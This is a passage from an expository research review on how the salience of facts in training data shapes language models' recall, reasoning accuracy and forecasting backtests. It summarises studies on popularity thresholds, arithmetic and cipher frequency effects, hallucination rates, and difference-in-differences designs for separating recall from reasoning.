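These models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the biographies were far more uniform than real text. But the researchers also tested published Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on PopQA. Larger models generally reached 60% accuracy on subjects with fewer page views. The relationship was again roughly a power law, though the slope differed between families. A popularity threshold that falls with model size may reconcile the earlier findings about size. Most of the least popular PopQA facts could have been below the threshold for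 every model that Mallen and colleagues tested, while the trivia questions with fewer than 100 documents could have included facts both above and below it.

### From thresholds to smooth curves and ceilings

Kandpal and colleagues' results are roughly *log-linear*, meaning each tenfold increase in exposure raises recall by about the same number of percentage points. This pattern can arise even if each fact has a threshold, with no recall below a certain frequency and reliable recall above it, as long as the thresholds differ between facts. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 100,000 documents. A model then learns none of the facts that appear in fewer than 10 documents and all of those that appear in more than 100,000. In between, the share it learns rises by 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Errors in measuring exposure smooth the curve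 further.

Suppose that a second model, ten times larger, trains on the same text. If every threshold is 14 times lower, the highest is about 7,000 documents. A researcher who compares items with 10,000 documents to items with 100,000 will find a gap of 25 points in the smaller model and none in the larger one, because the larger model recalls everything in both groups. A model that recalled nothing and reasoned equally well about both groups would also show no gap.

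The best current models are probably close to this ceiling for much well-known material, and recall of harder facts is improving quickly. On AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy in spring 2026 was 57%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the end of the year, the firm listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, although it had updated the test in the meantime. A salience comparison that worked on an older model may therefore show no effect on a newer one unless the researcher adds more obscure items.

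### Gradients measured by public attention

Li and Shi measured such a ceiling directly. They gave 36 models the name, type, place and month of each of 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and asked what the models knew about it. Another model judged the answers, counting an event as recognised only if the answer contained a correct, specific fact that was not in the prompt and could not have been guessed. Invented people and products scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses contribute very little to the recognition scores.

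The table groups the events into tenths by their Wikipedia page views in the first year and gives five of the ten groups.

| Group of events | Average views | Recognition | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed tenth | 2,415 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Third | 16,514 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Fifth | 67,583 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Eighth | 480,323 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Most viewed tenth | 3,312,033 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Li and Shi describe the rise as log-linear. Across the full range it averages about 11 points per tenfold increase in views, but the rate is about 6 between the first and third groups, 18 between the third and eighth, and 4 between the eighth and the last. A study of famous events alone would find almost no rise. Even the least viewed events were hardly obscure, since each had its own English Wikipedia article and at least 1,000 views.

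The researchers then split each event's total views into two factors: views on its busiest day (the peak) and effective duration (total views divided by the peak). A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the peak was associated with 13 more points of recognition, compared with 4 for duration. They suggest that most documents about an event appear at its climax and that later readers add little text, though they did not count documents to check.

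Total views alone explained 38.7% of the variation in recognition, and weighting peak and duration separately explained no more. This implies that a tenfold longer duration raises recognition about as much as a tenfold higher peak. Peaks matter more in the sample because they differ far more between events than durations do. A researcher choosing a proxy for news events can therefore use total views without losing much. GDELT article counts, usable for 118 of the events, explained only 9% of the variation.

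Models also recognised events from 2023 about 13 points less often than events from 2021 with the same number of views. There tends to be less training text about the months just before a cutoff, and a few of the models had cutoffs late in 2023. It is safer to compare famous and obscure events from the same period.

Older models showed a similar pattern on legal cases. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on factual questions about American federal cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion. On questions with checkable answers, error rates ranged from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases.

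The researchers ranked Supreme Court cases by PageRank, a score based on citations that gives more weight to those from prominent cases. Errors fell as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they began to fall much faster around the 90th percentile. The percentile scale alone could produce this apparent threshold. In a hypothetical set of cases, half have at least 10 citations, a tenth have at least 50 and a hundredth have at least 500. If accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in citations, it gains 7 points between the 50th and 90th percentiles and another 10 between the 90th and 99th. Plotted against percentile, accuracy would rise much faster after the 90th, even though its relationship to citations is log-linear throughout. Plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the PageRank score would show whether the slope really changes.

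Age complicates the comparison. The models made the fewest errors on cases from 1953 to 1969 and the most on the Court's oldest and newest cases. New cases have had little time to attract citations or commentary, so a researcher who ignores the year of a case could overestimate the effect of fame.

The largest of these studies, *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025), tested models on the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States, using more than 197,000 questions about the years 1980 to 2022. Answers within 10% of the true figure counted as correct. For each tenfold increase in a company's market value, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 2.5 for GPT-4o, 2.7 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.6 for GPT-4o mini.

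Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If each tenfold increase in market value multiplies the odds by the same factor, accuracy plotted against the logarithm of market value follows an S-shaped curve. With a factor of 2.7, a tenfold increase moves accuracy from 10% to 23%, from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. The change in percentage points is smallest near 0% and 100%, so comparing odds can reveal a gradient that looks negligible in percentage points, unless the model already gets everything right.

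Other measures of attention gave very different slopes. In GPT-4o, a rise of one standard deviation in the number of Robinhood users holding a company's shares multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, compared with only 1.02 for the same rise in unusual attention from Bloomberg subscribers. The comparison is loose because the two measures cover different years, but the Bloomberg measure mainly captures short bursts of interest, so it might be expected to track the amount of text about a company less closely.

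Revenue questions also test more than recall. Large companies often grow steadily, so a model that remembers one year's revenue may get within 10% of the next year's without having seen it. This would steepen the gradient. A stricter tolerance, or questions about years when revenue changed suddenly, would reduce the problem.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Shah and colleagues found that both correct and wrong answers became more common as companies got larger, so the share of questions on which the models gave no number fell. For each tenfold increase in market value, the odds that a model gave a wrong number rose by about 10% for GPT-4o and 83% for the smallest Llama model.

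AA-Omniscience records wrong answers and refusals separately. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. The firm therefore publishes a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly. It also publishes a net score that adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals.

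Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51%. Late in the year, the lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard was 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third lowest rate, 8%, so a low rate does not imply wide knowledge. GPT-6 Astra was no less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower rate, which suggests that few guesses on difficult open questions are right.

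Guesses affect accuracy much more on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a government survived a vote. As in the example of the two confidence votes, accuracy is *r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*, where *r* is the share of outcomes the model recalls and *a* is its accuracy on the rest. If a refusal counts as an error, *a* equals *g* × *c*, where *g* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model guesses and *c* is the chance that a guess is right.

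In a hypothetical example, a model recalls 70% of famous outcomes and 20% of obscure ones, a true difference of 50 percentage points, and its guesses are right half the time. The table shows what a researcher would measure if the model's guessing rates matched the hallucination rates above.

| Unknown answers guessed | Accuracy, famous | Accuracy, obscure | Measured gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 83.8% | 56.8% | 27.0 points |
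| 51% | 77.7% | 40.4% | 37.3 points |
| 4% | 70.6% | 21.6% | 49.0 points |

Someone comparing these three models would think the first relied on recall much less than the last, although all three recall the same outcomes.

If fame makes a model more likely to guess, the gradient in its scores overstates the difference in recall. Suppose a model recalls 20% of both famous and obscure outcomes. Of the outcomes it doesn't recall, it guesses on 92% of the famous ones and 4% of the obscure ones, and half its guesses are correct. It scores 56.8% on famous outcomes and 21.6% on obscure ones, a gradient of 35 points with no difference in recall. These values are extreme, but the company results show the same tendency.

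Researchers can remove this source of error by requiring an answer to every question, so that *g* is 1. Recall is then (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*). With *c* at one half, accuracies of 85% and 60% correspond to recall of 70% and 20%. Requiring answers may change how a model behaves, so it is useful to also run the test with refusals allowed and report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

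The correction works only if guesses succeed equally often for famous and obscure items, and they may not. Dahl and colleagues found that models credited a few justices with far more opinions than they had written. This bias produces correct answers whenever a favoured justice did write the opinion. If well-known justices wrote more of the well-known opinions, it would raise accuracy on famous cases even when the model remembered nothing about them. On forecasting questions, *c* also includes whatever the model can work out from the facts in the prompt and its background knowledge. The formula therefore treats some reasoning as guessing, and the success of that reasoning may also depend on how familiar the subject is.

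## Whether reasoning also improves on familiar material

Comparing famous with obscure items can separate recall from reasoning only if exposure helps reasoning less than it helps recall. Arithmetic is a convenient test of this, because the rule for multiplying two numbers doesn't depend on how often those numbers appear in text. Early experiments nevertheless found that models did far better with common numbers than rare ones. The effect seems weaker in stronger models, and memorized answers explain only part of it.

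### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They gave it a few solved examples, then asked it to multiply or add two numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. They counted how often each first number occurred in the training text, and compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of those numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

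Given two solved examples, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 78 percentage points between the two groups. It got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rarest of the numbers in these problems occurred millions of times in the training data.

Some of the gap must come from difficulty. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small and round numbers dominate ordinary text, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Comparing neighbouring numbers is fairer, and accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, although 24 may also be easier because it breaks into small factors. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim. They also found that the gap vanished on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After eight examples, the model got 99.6% right whatever the number.

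Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved copies during training, which made it possible to see when such gaps develop. The table gives the gap in multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between problems whose first number is in the most frequent tenth and those whose first number is in the least frequent tenth, when the prompt contained four solved examples.

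| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a sudden change after 65,000 steps, but the largest model's gap was already 47 points by then and had been growing fairly steadily. The small models on the left rarely got any multiplication right, so they had little accuracy to lose on rare numbers, and their small gaps don't mean they are immune to frequency. The gap should be widest when a model has learned the common cases but not yet the rare ones, and should close once it has learned both.

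Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, whose developers keep their training text secret. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* and the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) still rely on experiments from 2022 and 2023 for the frequency effect. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* cites evidence that accuracy depends far more on frequency than on model size, which is hard to reconcile with the Pythia results, where small models mostly failed even on common numbers. Repeating the measurements would also require harder arithmetic problems, since two-digit multiplication should be easy for current models.

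### Common and rare versions of the same task

Numbers differ in difficulty as well as frequency, so a better test keeps the difficulty fixed. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. On the web, people mostly use shifts of 1, 3 (Julius Caesar's choice) and 13 (a convention on message boards). GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can hardly explain this gap, since a shift of 2 lies between the other two.

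The same thing happened with other pairs of tasks. GPT-4 formed a word from the first letters of the words in a list 76% of the time, and from the second letters 3% of the time. It sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse with 32%. Web pages in the corpus that McCoy and colleagues searched mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. They mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

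The familiarity of the answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 13 51% of the time when they concealed an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when they concealed a jumble of unlikely words. It often replaced an unlikely word with a more likely one, such as "owl" with "own". In a salience study, this tendency could raise accuracy whenever the correct answer is a well-known name, even if the model has neither recalled the answer nor reasoned any better. Questions with the same two possible answers for every item, such as whether a government survived, largely avoid the problem.

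These results come from models that answered almost immediately. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning first. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early example, OpenAI's o1-preview, and most of the differences between common and rare versions disappeared. On the letter task, the model scored 100% on first letters and 99.9% on second letters.

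An effect can be hard to see when scores are that high, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model again did better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were ordinary sentences, but better with 13 when the answers were unlikely sentences. The familiarity of the answer still had a large effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

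The researchers could also see how many reasoning tokens the model produced, though not the reasoning itself. The model used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and letter tasks, even though accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs, the token counts were almost identical. A salience study of a strong model could use the same measure. If the model scores 95% on both famous and obscure items but uses many more reasoning tokens on the obscure ones, familiarity is still helping it.

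### Why familiar terms help

One explanation is that models retrieve answers from their training data. Somebody has probably written that 24 times 7 is 168, and people write more such calculations with common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues found slightly larger gaps when they ranked the calculations by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, 90 points instead of 78 for multiplication. But retrieval doesn't explain the cipher results very well, because the sentences came from a news site and probably nobody had published them in code.

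Models may also form better internal representations of terms they see often, and so calculate more accurately with them. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) read numbers' values from their internal representations with near-perfect accuracy in several open models. The remaining imprecision accounted for a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and adjusting the representations reduced those errors.

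*Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) provides evidence that the representations are a cause. During training, the researchers pushed small models' representations of numbers into a particular geometric pattern. They applied this pressure only to numbers in ordinary web text, not to the addition problems that made up 2% of the training text. The models still learned addition faster. Averaged over the training run, accuracy was 13 points higher in a model with 53 million parameters and 43.5 points higher in one with 190 million.

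Text that contains no arithmetic can therefore affect how well a model adds. This could explain the frequency gap only if models also learn better representations of common numbers than of rare ones. That seems likely, but these experiments don't establish it. If something similar applies to countries and politicians, ordinary news about a country could improve a model's reasoning about that country's next confidence vote, even if the news doesn't include the result.

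A model may also learn a procedure from many documents and apply it to new cases. The best evidence comes from Ruis and colleagues, who rarely found the answers to mathematical questions in the most influential documents of their sample. Documents that influenced the model's answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to other slope questions, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap, and neither did most control questions that only looked like the mathematical ones.

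The 100 most influential documents included pages showing how to calculate a slope, as code or as a formula, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Individual documents also had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than to factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the training text, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, and the overlap between questions supports their view. A bigger limitation for current models is that the study covered only pretraining, while developers now use later training to teach extended reasoning.

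Training a model on one procedure doesn't guarantee that it can carry out another. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on the output of simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, and that which skills improved depended on the algorithm. This fits GPT-4's results with ciphers, where it succeeded with shifts of 1 and 3 but failed with shifts of 2.

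### Memorized phrases inside written reasoning

Written reasoning can itself contain recall. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as it worked through problems step by step. At each token, they took the model's 20 likeliest candidates and checked whether the more probable ones also followed the preceding words more often in a large training corpus. They treated a close match as a sign of memorization. They calculated similar scores for words in the question and in earlier parts of the answer.

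In one case, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote "appearing 5", a common phrase on the web. Such short-range habits were the strongest of the three influences for up to 67% of wrong tokens, depending on the task. Correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones on ordinary school mathematics problems, but the reverse was true on unusual versions of the problems. Familiar phrases seem to help when the problem is familiar and to mislead when it isn't, which would produce a gradient even if the model had never seen the final answer to either kind of problem.

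The size of the effect is uncertain. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% on the unusual versions, but these were also harder because they used larger numbers, decimals or binary notation. On a task about capitalising book titles, the model did better on the unusual version when it reasoned in writing, scoring 53% on a rule that involved capitalising the last word and 27% on the usual rule. It scored 88% on the usual rule when it answered directly, so it apparently recalled many of the titles from memory and the written steps interfered.

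The memorization score also can't separate learned patterns that lead to errors from those that lead to correct answers. Sound derivations use common phrases too, and a model that has learned to subtract will usually rank the right digit highly, whether or not those digits often occur together. The scores did help locate errors, though. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was one of the wrong ones 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a randomly chosen token.

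### Learning rare procedures

If models learn procedures from text, they should learn common procedures before rare ones. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting two artificial tasks into the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each task used 100 arbitrary tokens. In one, the model had to learn a hidden order and use it to compare any two tokens. In the other, it had to learn a form of addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible problems. The researchers trained the models on half and tested them on the rest, so a model could not pass by retrieving answers.

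The frequency of problems in the training text ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one in every ten batches. Larger models learned tasks at frequencies where smaller models failed, and they solved the new problems as well as the ones they had seen. On the addition task, only the larger models at the higher frequencies moved from memorizing examples to applying the rule.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which different tasks compete for a limited number of internal features. Each feature has a utility

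*u* = π × λ,

where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature contributes to the task's answers. A model with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most useful ones. Rare tasks, and complicated tasks that need many minor features, fall off the end of the list until the model is large enough. This resembles the frequency threshold for facts, which also falls as models grow.

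Learning a rare task also requires the model to retain something from one example until the next. In small models, training on ordinary text tended to undo what the last example had taught. Larger models had already learned most of the common material, so training on it changed them less and left the rare task intact. To check this, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but inserted them in widely spaced clumps, and the models did worse as the gaps grew longer. Memorization may therefore be a step towards learning a rule, since the model has to remember individual cases long enough to combine them.

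The tasks were artificial and the largest model was small by current standards, so the thresholds don't carry over to commercial models. But the experiment is stronger evidence than the early arithmetic studies because the researchers set the frequencies themselves. It shows that reasoning depends on exposure to examples of the task rather than to the answer to the specific problem.

### A problem with no answer to recall

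In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no other arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The AI news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

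The model could not have recalled the answer because nobody had found it, and repeating the published conjecture would have led to the wrong conclusion. But many relevant methods were available. The problem has an 80-year literature, Erdős's grid construction uses number theory, and textbooks and papers explain the tools of both geometry and number theory. In the earlier formula for accuracy, *r* was zero and the success came entirely from *a*, the ability to answer without recalling the outcome.

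One success cannot show how *a* changes with exposure. The model might have done worse on an equally hard problem that few people had written about, because it would have had fewer partial results to build on. Accuracy could also be lower on famous open problems, because many good mathematicians have usually tried and failed to solve them, while an obscure problem may be open only because few have tried. A comparison of the two groups could then show a negative gradient even if the extra literature helped.

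### Gradients to expect from reasoning alone

Text can help a model with a question by stating the outcome, providing background on the subject, or demonstrating a method. Background and methods help with reasoning, and famous items usually have more background.

If every question needs the same method and the prompt contains all the relevant facts, reasoning alone should produce little or no gradient in a capable model. Working out whether 47 votes beat 45 is the same task for an election in a large country as for one on a remote island. The o1 results suggest that familiar names could still help a model on questions near the limit of its ability, or reduce the amount of reasoning it needs.

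Questions that depend on background knowledge are different. Suppose a forecast needs *k* background facts, and the model recalls each one independently with probability *q*. If its accuracy is *c* when it recalls all of them and *b* otherwise, then its accuracy from reasoning is

*a* = *b* + (*c* − *b*) × *q*^*k*.

Suppose *b* is 60%, *c* is 80%, and *q* is 0.61 for obscure subjects and 0.95 for famous ones, the recognition rates that Li and Shi measured for their least and most viewed news events. With one fact, accuracy rises from 72% for obscure subjects to 79% for famous ones, a gradient of 7 points. With three facts, it rises from 65% to 77%, a gradient of about 13 points. Both gradients appear without the model recalling any outcomes.

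If the model instead recalls the outcomes themselves at those same rates and gets 60% of the remainder right, accuracy rises from 84% to 98%. That gradient of about 14 points is almost the same size as the one produced by reasoning with remembered facts. The accuracy levels differ, because reasoning alone cannot exceed 80% in this example, however famous the subject. But a researcher would need to know how predictable the events were to use that difference.

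Stronger models should show smaller reasoning gradients on questions of this kind, since *q* approaches 1 for obscure subjects as well. Results may be less predictable for problems that call for different methods. If famous programming or mathematics problems tend to use common techniques, a model could do much better on them without having seen any of their solutions, as GPT-4 did with the common ciphers. Matching problems by difficulty for humans would not remove this advantage, because people who can decode a shift of 3 can usually decode a shift of 2.

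## What a salience gradient can identify, and under which assumptions

A salience gradient may come from recall, background knowledge or differences in difficulty, and accuracy figures alone can't separate these explanations, however many questions the researcher asks. The researcher also has to make an assumption about how accuracy would have varied with salience if the model had recalled nothing. That assumption is much easier to defend for some comparisons than for others.

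### One gradient, several explanations

Let *E* be a model's exposure to the answers to a group of questions, *B* its background knowledge of the subjects, and *D* the difficulty of the questions. The earlier formula for accuracy then becomes

*r*(*E*) + (1 − *r*(*E*)) × *a*(*D*, *B*),

with *r* again the share of outcomes recalled and *a* the accuracy on the rest. If the recalled questions would otherwise have been as hard as the others, recall adds *r* × (1 − *a*) to accuracy. This is the share of questions that the model gets right only because it remembers the outcome. The gradient between famous and obscure items is the difference in this recall gain plus the difference in *a*.

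In the confidence-vote example, the model got 85% of the famous votes and 65% of the obscure ones right. The table shows four ways to produce those figures, all assuming that the model recalls none of the obscure results.

| Famous results recalled | Accuracy on the other famous votes | Points from recall | Points from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 65% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 75% | 10 | 10 |
| 0% | 85% | 0 | 20 |
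| 70% | 50% | 35 | −15 |

The last row would apply if the famous votes were harder to predict. The points from reasoning could come from difficulty, background knowledge or both.

### When a model has already seen the outcomes

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) makes a more general argument about economists who ask models to "forecast" the past. They want to know what the model would have predicted had it been trained only on text from before the forecast date, but they have only the real model, which was also trained on reports of the outcome. At best, they can tell it to ignore what it learned about later events.

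A correct forecast may then mean that the model followed the instruction and reasoned well, or ignored it and recalled the answer. If the forecast is wrong, the model may have reasoned without recall and failed, or repeated what it remembered people believing at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every possible answer from the missing model is consistent with the real model's answers, so the model's forecasting skill is *not identified*. Fine-tuning a model to forget later events doesn't help if the researcher sees only its answers, because it may have learned only to keep the information out of them.

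In one test, GPT-4o was told to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether quarterly growth in the American economy exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction seems to have had no effect. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, although that figure can cover only about five quarters.

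They also point out that when a model fails to recall an event in a memory test, this is only weak evidence that it hasn't memorized the event, since a different prompt might still elicit the answer. A researcher who drops every event the model recalls in testing has therefore not ruled out recall in the remaining sample.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) bounds the score a model would get without recall. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The bounds assume only that recall never makes the average score worse and that a model cannot recall events from after its cutoff. If a model averages 0.12 on past events, its score without recall could be anything from 0.12 to 1, and more questions will not narrow that range.

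These results are worst cases because they allow any relationship between a model's score and the score it would have had without recall. Researchers often have good reason to rule out most of those relationships. For example, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) states its causal assumptions and uses them to estimate how word counts in training text affect factual answers, without retraining any model. A salience comparison also has to assume that reasoning alone would have produced some known gap between famous and obscure items.

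### How famous items differ from obscure ones

Comparing famous with obscure disasters partly means comparing different kinds of disaster in different kinds of country, because news coverage depends on both. Cai and colleagues found that coverage of disasters and terrorist attacks rose with the number of deaths, the size of the affected country's economy and its trade with the country doing the reporting. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) estimated that a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage on American television news. A disaster in Africa needed about 40 times as many deaths as a similar one in Eastern Europe.

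Such differences matter when they affect how predictable the outcomes are. If governments survive 90% of confidence votes in large, stable countries and 70% elsewhere, a model that always answers "survived" shows a 20-point gradient without recall or real reasoning. Human forecasts made at the time are a useful control, and Zhang and Stadie use them to measure difficulty. But an obscure question may attract only a few forecasters, and their average is then a poor measure of its difficulty.

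The way researchers find their questions can also create a gradient. A forecasting website may cover every vote in a large country but cover votes on a remote island only during a crisis. Similarly, questions written from old news articles may leave out unsurprising results from obscure places because nobody reported them. The obscure group would then contain too many upsets, and the model would look worse on it for that reason alone. Starting from a complete list, such as every confidence vote in official parliamentary records, avoids this problem.

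### Reports from before and after an outcome

Text written before a vote can describe the small party's complaints or the polls, but only text written afterwards can contain the result, and it usually does. A single article count mixes the two, so it is better to count them separately and test whether later coverage predicts accuracy among items with similar earlier coverage.

How well this works depends on the event, since an election has months of earlier coverage and an earthquake has almost none. Reports from before the official date can also reveal the answer, for instance when a party announces the night before how it will vote. Later articles also contain background, so their effect is not purely due to recall.

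Zhang and Stadie separated the two kinds of text by experiment. They continued training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 95 million tokens, including news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions. One copy saw articles that stated the outcomes, while the other saw matching articles with the outcomes removed. They randomized the number of articles per question, from 0 to 64, so it did not depend on how important or predictable an event was.

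Training on the outcomes made no difference on questions with no articles. It improved the Brier score by about 0.01 on questions with one article, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. Articles without outcomes also helped. On the questions they covered, the copy trained on them scored 0.036 better than the original model, a larger gain than the average of 0.024 from adding the outcomes. Some of the 0.036 may reflect general effects of the extra training. Even so, the experiment shows that background text can matter as much as the answer, and a gradient in total coverage would include both effects.

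### Surprising outcomes

Some events become famous because they were unexpected. A government that loses a vote it was expected to win gets far more coverage than one that survives as predicted. This works against the other confounders, because the famous outcomes, which are easier to recall, are then also harder to predict by reasoning.

The two effects can cancel. Suppose that, without recall, a model would get 80% of expected results right and 40% of surprising ones. The obscure group contains only expected results, while half of the famous group are surprises, so *a*, the accuracy without recall, is 80% for the obscure group and 60% for the famous one. If the model recalls half of the famous results and none of the obscure ones, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, on the famous group. This matches its score on the obscure group, so the gradient is zero even though the model recalled half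 of the famous results.

Surprises also offer the most sensitive test for recall. In Zhang and Stadie's simplified model, recall moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the truth. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times as large, and the squared error (1 − *w*)² times as large. If *b* is the Brier score of the honest forecast, recall therefore improves the score by

*b* × *w* × (2 − *w*).

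Suppose *w* is one half. If the model would have given a 90% chance to what happened without recall, *b* is 0.01 and recall improves its score by less than 0.01. If it would have given only a 20% chance, *b* is 0.64 and the improvement is 0.48. In both cases, the improvement is three quarters of what full recall would give.

The experiment with the two copies broadly supports the formula. With 64 articles per question, the benefit of seeing outcomes rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted too large a benefit for the hardest fifth, where the model's forecasts moved less towards the truth. A researcher can use this pattern by reporting results for surprising and expected outcomes separately. High accuracy on famous outcomes that informed people failed to predict is hard to explain without recall.

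### Subtracting the gap that remains after the cutoff

A model cannot recall outcomes from after its training text ends, so the gap in performance between famous and obscure items after this cutoff shows how much of the gradient arises without recall. Subtracting that gap from the one before the cutoff gives a *difference-in-differences* estimate of recall's contribution. Researchers have tried this with programming problems, using mentions on the code-sharing site GitHub to measure salience.

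In an invented example, a researcher tests a model on famous and obscure votes from the year before its cutoff and the year after.

| Votes | Famous | Obscure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After the cutoff | 65% | 58% | 7 points |

The estimate is 20 minus 7, or 13 points. It depends on the assumption that the gap before the cutoff would also have been 7 points if the model had seen none of the outcomes. The questions may become harder or easier overall, as long as the change affects both groups equally.

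A salience gradient has an advantage over a plain comparison of accuracy before and after the cutoff, because a loss of accuracy that affects famous and obscure items equally cancels out. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so that no outcome could be in the training text. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, relative to human forecasters. The researchers attribute this to the models' knowledge going out of date as events move further from the cutoff.

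Steady accuracy across the cutoff does not rule out recall either. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months and found no drop in accuracy after the models' cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie cite evidence that accuracy can also stay steady when a language model has written or reworded the questions, even if the tested models trained on the source material.

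The 13 points are the difference between what recall added to accuracy on famous votes and on obscure ones, not the share of outcomes the model recalled. Under the stronger assumption that *a* is 65% for famous votes and 58% for obscure ones in both periods, recall added 15 points to the first group and 2 to the second. Dividing by 1 − *a* gives recall of 43% of the famous results and 5% of the obscure ones. Recall that adds the same number of points to both groups cancels out of the estimate, so the researcher should also report the change within each group.

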